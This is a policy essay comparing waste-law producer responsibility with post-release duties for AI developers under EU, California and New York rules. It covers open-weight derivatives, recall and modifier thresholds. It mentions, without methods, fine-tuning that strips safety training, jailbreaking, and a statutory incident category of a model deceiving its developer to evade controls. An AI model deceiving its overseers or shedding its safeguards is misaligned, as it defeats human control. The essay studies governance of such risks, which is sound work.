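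Ishimura estimated that an extra 1,000 yen per person in payments would increase the recycling of plastic packaging by about 2 kg. The average payment was only 32.7 yen per person, which at that rate would add about 65 grams. Most of the increase must have had another cause, and the ready supply of buyers is a plausible one. For bottles, the average payment was 1.1 yen, and Ishimura found no clear effect.

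Something similar may be true of small firms that modify AI models. A firm with three employees might benefit more from a free testing service whose staff know the original model than from a small grant to do its own testing.

### Packaging schemes that have just begun

The newest schemes have produced few results so far. Seven American states had passed EPR laws for packaging by 2025, but only Oregon's, which started that July, was fully running. Rachal and Quinn (2026) report in *By the numbers* that nearly 3,000 producers took part in its first months. The PRO collected $167.9 million, and producers reported selling almost 410,000 tons of covered products. These figures show that firms registered and paid, but not yet whether Oregon recycles more. It is also too early to judge the EU's new packaging regulation, which, as Siefridt notes, has applied only since 12 August 2026.

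California's scheme will be far larger. Its PRO expects a budget of more than $9 billion over five years, according to Rachal's *California packaging EPR budget expected to exceed $9B in next 5 years* (2026). The law requires producers to use less plastic by 2032, but the state is still working out how much they used at the start. It expects to raise its estimate in November 2027, once more producers have supplied usable data, as Rachal reports in *SB 54 plastic tonnage baseline expected to rise, CalRecycle says* (2026).

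Revising the baseline can greatly change how much plastic producers must eliminate. If a law requires a 25% cut and the baseline is 4 million tons, producers have to eliminate 1 million tons. If officials then correct the baseline to 5 million tons, producers have to eliminate 1.25 million, even though nobody has used any more plastic.

Governments that want AI developers to reduce misuse would also need to measure a baseline before the new duties began. They could learn from Japan by introducing a duty in stages. If some model hubs had to pass on complaints to developers a year earlier than others, researchers could compare the two groups. This would be harder with the most advanced developers, because they are few and differ in many ways.

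### Which tasks would suit AI models?

EPR has done best at collection, where the law specifies the products, officials can weigh them, and fees pay for the containers and lorries. It has done worse at reuse, which usually has no target of its own, and at high-quality treatment, which the recycling target barely measures. A post-release duty for an AI developer is therefore more likely to work if someone can define the task, check whether the developer has done it, and fund it.

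A duty to respond to reports of faults and misuse could meet all three conditions. A law could define a valid report and set a deadline, a regulator could measure how long each reply took, and developers could estimate the staff they would need. A quick reply may be useless, so the regulator would also have to read a random sample of closed cases, much as Japanese inspectors check the quality of the plastic as well as its weight.

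Testing derivatives is possible on a limited scale. For example, a developer could test the 100 most downloaded derivatives of its model every three months, using tests a regulator had approved. With a fixed number, the cost would be fairly predictable, and an outside laboratory could repeat some of the tests. But these tests would miss derivatives that people keep on their own computers. The regulator would also need to add some less popular derivatives that looked dangerous, because a list based only on downloads would favour popular derivatives in the way that recycling targets based on weight favour heavy materials.

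Publishing test results and answering modifiers' questions would be easier still. Anyone can check whether a document exists, and the developer already has most of the information. The document's quality is harder to judge, but modifiers could complain if it left out something they needed.

By contrast, a duty to reduce a model's total misuse would fail because there is no reliable way to measure it. A duty to restore the safeguards on every modified copy would also fail, because the developer cannot reach the copies.

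Funding is also harder for AI than for waste. A battery producer can add a few cents to the price of each battery, but most open-weight models have no price. A large company could pay for post-release work out of its income from hosted models or other products. A university laboratory that releases a model for free has no such income, so it would need a grant, a shared service or lighter duties.

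The WEEE Forum recommends judging electronic waste schemes by the services they provide as well as the weight they collect. That approach would suit AI, because a regulator can check that a developer has a staffed contact point even when it cannot count the frauds committed with the developer's models. But a developer could provide every required service while misuse of its models increased, so governments would need separate research into the harm, preferably by researchers the developers do not choose.

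## What can developers still do after releasing a model?

Suppose a developer learns a month after release that a short prompt makes its model write working code for breaking into hospital networks. If the developer hosts the model, it can block the prompt the same afternoon, search its logs for accounts that used the prompt, and close those accounts. If it published the weights, it can announce the fault and offer a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep it.

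| Act | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Changes the model for every user at once | Publishes new weights, which each user may ignore |
| Restrict | Refuses requests and closes accounts | Sets licence terms, which need a court to enforce them |
| Monitor | Can examine requests and answers | Sees download counts and whatever people report |
| Withdraw | Switches the model off | Deletes its own page and asks model hubs to delete copies |
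| Warn | Writes to every account holder | Posts a notice and writes to any downloaders it can identify |
| Document | Publishes and corrects test results | Does the same |
| Receive incident reports | Checks each report against its logs | Relies on the reporter to say which model and version was involved |
| Publish a safer successor | Can retire the old model | Cannot retire the old model |

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still warn the people using the model but can no longer stop them from using it. How well it can warn them depends on what it arranged before release. Meta, for example, makes people accept conditions before they download its Llama models. A developer that also asks for contact details has a mailing list for warnings, much as a carmaker has a register of owners. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) finds that "gated"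 models of this kind account for only about 3.6% of downloads from Hugging Face. The list also misses anyone who gets the file from a person who downloaded it.

### Why no recall reaches every copy

An open-weight model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot find the copies on private computers. Searching public hubs for identical files would miss many copies too, because people convert models into other formats, which changes the files. Quantisation, for instance, stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models in this way accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads in the records Longpre and colleagues analysed. People who download from these groups never visit the original developer's page, where a warning would appear.

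Deleting a released model doesn't always stop people from downloading it. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted the Hugging Face copy that most people used of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in 2022. Others uploaded it again. Among all the models uploaded to the site between August 2024 and August 2025, one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the second most downloaded, with 2.4% of downloads, and another, labelled "archive", had a further 1.1%.

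Runway was not trying to remove a dangerous model, and Hugging Face had no evident reason to delete the copies. With a court order or an agreed list of dangerous models, hubs could have made the copies much harder to find. That would be worth doing because many people who misuse a model are not determined enough to search for it. But it would reduce new downloads without affecting the copies people already have.

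### How many derivatives are there?

Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). New models are most often built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Among new models derived from existing ones, the share based on Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share based on Meta's models fell from a peak of 44% to 11%, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026).

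In a report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in summer 2026 and about 180 to 210 new ones a day. At that rate there would be roughly 175,000 by the end of November, which fits 凤凰网's figure of more than 170,000. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were over 300,000. It may have counted derivatives on other hubs or used a broader definition. Alibaba could not review that many by hand, and neither Hugging Face's count nor Alibaba's includes the derivatives that companies keep to themselves.

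Most of these models have hardly any users. Across Hugging Face, 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. If the same pattern held for Qwen, about 2,300 derivatives would account for nearly all the downloads, few enough that a large company could test them automatically.

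However, download counts are only a rough guide to use. Some software downloads a model automatically every time engineers test the software, and a person who downloads a model once can run it for years. To reduce the distortion, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and often excluded models more than a year old. Even a perfect count would measure only how widely a model had spread, not how much harm it could do, since a fraudster needs only one copy.

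### How well do people record a model's ancestry?

Information about a model's origin often gets lost when someone builds it into an application. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used models whose licences require anyone who passes the model on to keep its copyright notice. Even when a model came with that notice and the full licence text, only 5.75% of the applications kept the notice.

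People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can name its parent model in a field on its page, but the name they give may be useless. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats these names as unverified, because people often type them by hand or let software fill in a reference that matches no public model. A folder name on the uploader's computer would be an example.

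Safety information is also lost as people adapt models and release new versions. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the records of 1.86 million models to trace which were derived from which. They then compared the model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's uses and risks, of parent models and their derivatives. A parent's card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives had automatically generated cards. A short card could be adequate if it named the right parent and linked to that parent's card.

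The child model also had a different licence, usually a more permissive one, in about 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs for which Laufer and colleagues could compare licences. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the terms. Derivatives that drop it mostly adopt the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which has such restrictions. The original developer may have permitted some of these changes, but a user who reads only the derivative's licence will not know about the original restrictions. Losing them is serious because a licence is the only means an open-weight developer has left to restrict how the model is used.

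The most recent large study suggests that even popular models are poorly documented. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool collects the facts a later user would need and arranges them in a standard list. It found a licence for 73% of the models and training datasets for 39%. The fields covering evaluation, limitations and ethical considerations were on average only 19.5% complete. The tool may have missed facts that developers gave in ordinary prose, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

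Researchers are trying to infer a model's ancestry from its weights, so that they don't have to rely on uploaders being honest or careful. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model has a single parent and that no intermediate model is missing. But people sometimes merge several models into one, and a company may fine-tune a model privately before someone publishes a further version. The method is therefore better suited to mapping a complete public family of models than to tracing a suspicious file of unknown origin.

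### What the EU requires after release

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a model on its provider, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. As with batteries, supplying it free of charge counts. The main rules concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In its guidance for providers, the European Commission generally includes models that can produce language, images or video and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.)

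Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, sets out the duties by article. Article 53 requires a provider to:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities;
- give firms that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Providers have to keep the two sets of documentation up to date throughout the model's life, so these duties continue after release.

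Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties under Article 55. The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider can contest this and the Commission can designate smaller models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

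A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties listed in Article 53 and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing an EU representative. To qualify, it must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must not charge for the model. Putting the model on a public hub does not count as charging. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

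The European Commission justifies the documentation exemption for open-weight models partly by the transparency that openness brings. But people who modify a model cannot learn from its weights which safety tests it failed, and developers of open models disclose less than they used to. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Documentation is also one of the few things an open-weight developer can do as well as a hosted one, so the EU has removed a duty that these developers could easily perform. The exemption does reduce the burden on small laboratories, but a shorter form would have achieved much of that reduction.

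For an open-source model below the systemic-risk threshold, the developer's remaining duties are the copyright policy and the summary of training data. Neither deals with faults discovered after release.

For models above the threshold, publishing the weights makes some duties harder to carry out. The provider can still evaluate an open-weight model as thoroughly as a hosted one, but protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. The provider can also report the incidents it hears about, but it will hear about fewer without logs.

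### How the EU enforces these rules

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Detailed rules for evaluations and fines followed on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

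An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but left unchanged the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement, will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 if the system is part of a regulated product, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

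The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models, and tools for complaints and whistleblowers. A firm that finds a fault in a model can therefore tell a regulator even if the model's developer ignores it. By 1 September the Commission had written to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), and these letters may lead to formal investigations. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so it will have to choose its cases carefully.

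On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes recall as the strongest measure in the Act. For AI systems, the Act distinguishes withdrawal, which aims to stop further supply, from recall, which aims to get the system returned, taken out of service or disabled. A provider of open weights can obey a withdrawal order, at least on its own pages. It can try to obey a recall order by asking known users to delete their copies, but it cannot make them do so or check that they have.

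### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

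The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

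The first barely applies to open weights, because anyone may download and change them. Ordinary fraud with a released model would not normally count as an incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The state legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. The amended version covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

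Reporting deadlines apply only once a developer knows about an incident. A developer that hosts its model may find an incident in its logs, while an open-weight developer will probably learn of one from a victim, a researcher or a newspaper. Neither state requires developers to search for misuse of published weights, so a developer could report every incident it discovered and still know about very few. California partly makes up for this by letting members of the public report incidents directly to the state.

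### A lifecycle duty for software that anyone can copy

Software has the same problem of uncontrolled copies, and the EU already regulates what software makers do after release. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

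From then on, a manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. It has to list the product's components, test the product regularly, give outsiders an address for reporting faults, and provide free security updates. If it finds a fault in a component that someone else maintains, including an open-source one, it must tell the maintainer. It has to make a fix available and tell users about it, but it does not have to find and repair every copy.

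The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, other than manufacturers, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. An example is a foundation that maintains a widely used program. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. It must report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that it helps develop the software. Authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act. Volunteers who contribute code to a project they do not run have none of these duties.

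This division would suit AI models fairly well. A company that releases weights to win customers could have a manufacturer's duties, and a non-profit that maintains a family of models could have a steward's. It is uncertain whether the Act already covers weights, because it defines software as computer code and a file of weights is mostly numbers. The Act would cover an application that people install, even if it contained a model.

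But fixing a model is harder than fixing a program. A software update often changes a few lines and leaves the user's settings intact. A corrected model has different weights, so anyone who fine-tuned the original may have to repeat the fine-tuning. If Moonshot issued a corrected Kimi K2.5, Cursor would have to redo at least some of the training that produced Composer 2. Cursor might reasonably decide to add a filter to its product instead.

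Users of ordinary software also usually want the update, because the vulnerability puts them at risk. But criminals want to keep a model that will help them commit crimes, and they can learn from the announcement of a fix which version to look for. A duty to publish fixes would therefore help with accidents and with attacks on a model's users, but much less with deliberate misuse by those users.

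### Should responsibility follow control?

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that governments should give each duty to whoever can still affect the outcome. In Buytaert's example, Drupal is not responsible for a fraudulent website that someone runs on it. But when a researcher privately reports a vulnerability, Drupal's security team keeps it secret while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. For AI, Buytaert would make model hubs responsible for recording where a model came from and checking that its files are intact, while developers, product builders and users would have their own duties.

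Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes a similar change in the organisation's voluntary guidance. The first version, from 2023, focused on the companies that provide models. In 2024, after public comments, the organisation extended the guidance to those who modify models, host them or build applications with them.

The principle is practical because it requires only acts that someone can perform. The original developer would have to publish test results, answer reports and warn users, but would not have to restore the safeguards on a stranger's copy. A law that required the impossible would either go unenforced or amount to a ban on open release that no legislature had openly debated.

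But an open-weight developer chose to give up control when it could have hosted the model instead. If duties shrink along with control, a developer can shed them by publishing the weights, while a competitor that can still intervene remains obliged to do so. The AI Act's open-source exemption already has a somewhat similar effect for smaller models.

Buytaert answers that the developer controls the decision to release and is responsible for it. How well this answers the question depends on what the responsibility includes. If it means only testing the model before release, the developer has no further duty once the tests are done, however badly things turn out. If it means answering for whatever the developer could foresee, it may include much misuse by strangers, for which Buytaert holds the users responsible. Buytaert would allow a government to block a release only if the model would make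 catastrophic harm much easier and the block would meaningfully reduce the danger. Developers could therefore lawfully release a wide range of models while other people bear the later costs.

Battery law suggests a way to deal with those costs, since it makes producers pay to collect batteries they no longer control. Control is a good guide to who should do a job, but not necessarily to who should pay for it. An open-weight developer that cannot monitor its model could still help fund research into misuse.

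The timing of a regulator's assessment of control also matters. When someone reports a fault, a developer may truthfully say that it has no contact list, no staff who remember the model and no money to retrain it, even though it could have arranged all of these before release. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with this by fixing the support period in advance, so a manufacturer cannot end its duties early by disbanding the team. A similar period for open-weight models would have to reflect how long people use them. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, was still among the most downloaded models nearly three years after it came out.

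## Who answers for a model that someone else has modified?

A developer that promises to support its model for five years needs to know which models the promise covers. If someone else fine-tunes the model, either the developer or that person could be responsible for the result. Battery law settles a similar question with one short rule, but AI law and proposals for it contain several rules that give different answers for the same modified model.

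### When a used battery gets a new producer

An electric car battery that no longer holds enough charge for long journeys may still be good for storing solar power at home. If a firm buys old car batteries, rebuilds them as home storage units and sells them, it becomes their producer under Article 56(2) of the European Union's Batteries Regulation (2023) and must pay for their collection and treatment.

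The rule applies to whoever first supplies, in a member state, a battery that results from one of these operations:

- preparation for re-use, such as checking and repairing a discarded battery so that someone can use it again;
- repurposing, which means using a battery or its parts for something other than the original purpose, or preparing a discarded battery for such a use;
- remanufacturing, which means taking a used battery apart, assessing all its cells and restoring it to at least 90% of its original capacity for the original purpose.

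An authority therefore only has to establish what the firm did to the battery and whether it supplied the changed battery. The authority does not have to ask whether the original maker could have foreseen the change, how much work the change took, or whether the change made the battery more dangerous.

The original producer may already have paid towards the battery's disposal. Article 56(5) lets the original and new producers share the costs of collection, treatment, public information and reporting, as long as the original producer bears no additional costs. Suppose the original producer has paid €60 and the rebuilt battery will cost €80 to treat. The two firms could agree to put the €60 towards the bill, but the new producer would have to pay the other €20.

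Fine-tuning a model creates an extra copy and leaves the original in circulation, whereas rebuilding a battery still leaves only one battery to collect. The original developer therefore has to remain responsible for its own version, whatever the modifier owes. Sparing the first producer any extra cost is also harder to justify for AI, because a derivative's danger may come mostly from what the original learned in training. If a base model can write code for attacking hospital networks and a modifier only removes its refusals, the original developer has supplied most of what makes the derivative dangerous.

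### A third of the original training

The AI Act acknowledges that people may fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one but does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as published by the trade site PPC Land (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator is whether the modifier used more than one-third of the computing used to train the original.

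For example, take a model whose training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is:

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ FLOP

A company could fine-tune this model 10,000 times, using 10²¹ FLOP each time, without exceeding the threshold. It is unclear whether further fine-tuning would exceed it, because, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, the Commission did not specify whether successive modifications add up.

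The threshold is relative because training compute grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data. Fine-tuning a model with ten times as many parameters on the same data takes about ten times as much compute. A fixed threshold would therefore apply to people who modify large models but exempt those who do the same work on small ones.

If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) presents these figures as the ordinary thresholds, but the guidelines use them only as a fallback. For a model without systemic risk that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the ordinary threshold is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the fallback is 90 times lower. A developer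 that keeps its training compute secret could therefore cause some customers who modify its model to count as providers.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own change, including the new training data. Its copyright policy and public data summary need cover only that data. As under the battery rule, each firm accounts for its own contribution. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models.

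The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first, but Composer 2 may be one that does. If the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing, as Cursor's vice-president said, Cursor used roughly three times as much as Moonshot had, or nine times the threshold. Cursor might still argue that a coding model is too specialised to count as general-purpose. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, reject that argument in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025). They point out that people write code for banks, medical devices and power grids, so a model that only writes code can still cause many kinds of harm.

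It may also be unclear who modified the model. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's service, the developer still holds the weights, and the Commission says control of the weights may matter in deciding who made the modification. With open weights, the modifier has its own copy, so this question rarely arises.

These thresholds could change. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2026) identifies contradictions within the Act's rules on these models and between the Act and the guidelines.

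### A separate rule for high-risk systems

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider. These systems are complete products for sensitive uses such as recruitment, as opposed to the models inside them. The original provider must then, where relevant, tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026). Anyone who repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use also becomes a provider. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job applicants.

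A modification is substantial under the AI Act if the original provider did not plan for it in its initial assessment and it either changes the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the Act. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) observes that this definition does not transfer easily to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. Even for systems, it can be hard to tell when a routine update counts as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Rules for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act* warns that this uncertainty could deter investment in healthcare and education.

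### Small changes with large effects

Compute is a good measure of how much training a modifier did, but a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model became. Williams and colleagues describe research in which people removed a model's safety training at relatively low cost while largely preserving its capabilities. In another study, researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary, harmless data and accidentally weakened their safeguards. A modifier can therefore make a model more dangerous with little compute, and sometimes without knowing it.

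Making a model more capable can also take little compute. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others of ways to improve a model after its basic training, such as teaching it to use a search engine. Most of the methods improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. For the model in the example above, 1% is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of the threshold. These gains were on particular tests and do not translate directly into danger, but they show that a modification using little compute can have a large effect.

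Modifiers can also let a model work longer on each problem without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules based on training compute and finds that none attaches duties to the computing a model uses while it runs. Regulators also have to trust the figures companies report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor any other jurisdiction it examines has an independent technical way to check them.

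In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold but adding a second test, which they call consequence scanning. The modifier works through what could go wrong because of the change, and becomes a provider if the scan reveals major risks, even if the change took very little computing. For example, letting a model look up documents in an ordinary company archive and use them in its answers would not normally make the company a provider, but connecting the model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might. They also count jailbreaking and related interventions as substantial modifications.

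Consequence scanning would help a firm that wants to act responsibly but has not thought about the risks. Someone who deliberately removes safeguards will not do an honest scan, though a regulator could do one afterwards. The test also lacks the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that a small firm can find out before it starts whether the rules apply. Under Hacker and Holweg's proposal, small firms could comply more simply but would still be liable for harm.

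Hacker and Holweg also suggest keeping a copy of the base model so that investigators can test whether it produces the same harmful output as the derivative. If it doesn't, they think it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the modifier. This test would work for a summariser that invents diagnoses only after fine-tuning, but it would be misleading if the modifier had removed the model's safety training. The original would refuse the harmful request and appear blameless, even though the knowledge in the derivative's answer came from the original.

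In a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider measuring the change in behaviour directly. A tester could compare the two models' overall capabilities or their answers to each of a set of questions. Removing safety training might barely change a model's scores in mathematics or coding, so comparing capabilities could miss it. Comparing answers would reveal it, provided the questions included some that the original model refused. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide how much change makes a new model.

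### What the original developer could have foreseen

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (July 2026), uses foreseeability to decide when the original developer stops being an AI model's manufacturer. The bill has no force unless a US state adopts it. It would cover AI models that can work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and that could cause death or other serious harm if they ran without meaningful human control. It would also cover developers that carry out a training run above a compute threshold, for which the draft suggests 10²⁶ FLOP.

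The original developer would be the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model. This exception applies only if the alteration materially changes the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at the last update. The alteration must also be the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold someone responsible. The developer has to prove both points on the balance of probabilities.

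Under the bill, a substantial alteration never includes routine fine-tuning or any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". The exception therefore covers very little for open-weight models. Every major developer knows that people remove safety training from published weights, so it could hardly claim that such a change was unforeseeable. A developer might still qualify for the exception if a modifier used a technique that nobody had thought of when the model was released.

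Even if the developer remains the manufacturer, the injured person would have to show that the model was defective and caused the harm. If the developer had released the weights or might do so, courts would consider, among other things, whether it had tested how easily people could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. If several companies contributed to the harm, the injured person could recover the whole amount from any of them, and that company could then recover from the others according to what each contributed. The original developer could not use a contract to shift its share to its customers.

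The bill is therefore nearly the reverse of the battery rule, under which a firm that rebuilds a battery takes on the duties for it and cannot pass extra costs back to the first producer. Under the bill, the original developer stays liable after another firm fine-tunes its model, though that firm may share the liability. This makes more sense for a defect that was in the model from the start, because fine-tuning does not remove the developer's contribution to it. It makes less sense for a danger that the modifier added, since a developer may foresee that someone will add dangerous data but not who or when.

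### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, combines foreseeability with risk. It lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

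Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law defines a substantial modification for that product, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

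The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect. A mechanic who fits a new motor to a bicycle, for example, has not touched the brakes. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so a modifier may struggle to point to an unaffected part. The original manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Hacker and Holweg want a firm to become a manufacturer under the Directive whenever it becomes a provider under the AI Act. That would be simpler, but it would also carry any weakness in the AI Act's test over into liability law.

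The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. As under the battery rules, a hobbyist would be exempt, but a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers probably would not be. If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for defects in that software. As with the Cyber Resilience Act, it is less certain whether a file of weights on its own counts as software.

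### California's vetoed bill

California nearly divided responsibility differently in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to take reasonable care that neither the models nor their derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. They would have kept that duty unless a modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The modifier would then have become a developer itself.

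For a model just above the bill's minimum size, that threshold was 30% of the original training compute, close to the EU's third. But the threshold was a fixed amount, so it would have been a smaller share for larger models. In the EU, someone whose modification falls below the threshold doesn't take on a provider's duties. California's bill would have gone further by making the original developer expressly responsible for guarding against what the derivative might do.

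Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings. His first objection also applies to compute thresholds for modifiers, since a small, specialised modification can also be dangerous.

### The rules applied to three modified models

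Suppose a developer commercially releases the weights of a model whose training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the AI Act presumes that it has systemic risk. Three people or organisations then modify it:

- A hospital fine-tunes it with 10²¹ FLOP to summarise patients' notes, and uses it only on its own wards.
- A hobbyist removes its safety training with 10²⁰ FLOP and uploads the result for free.
- A company trains it further with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which makes it much better at science and coding, and sells access to it.

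The table shows who would answer for each version. SB 1047 would not have covered a model this small, so its row assumes that the original took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million.

| Rule | Hospital's summariser | Version without safety training | Much more capable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery rule, by analogy | No new producer, because the hospital does not supply the model to anyone | No new producer, because the hobbyist does not supply it commercially | The company becomes the producer |
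| AI Act guidelines | The hospital is not a provider | The hobbyist is not a provider by the compute test, though the change in risk might count | The company is not a provider by the compute test, though the change in capability might count |
| AI Act rule on high-risk systems | The hospital becomes a provider if it uses the summaries for a high-risk purpose, such as emergency triage | Does not apply to a model on its own | Applies only if the company puts the model to a high-risk use |
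| Hacker and Holweg's test | Depends on whether the scan reveals major risks, such as false statements about patients | The hobbyist becomes a provider | The company becomes a provider if the scan reveals major new risks |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | The original developer remains the manufacturer | The original developer remains the manufacturer | The original developer remains a manufacturer unless it proves the exception; the company may be one too |
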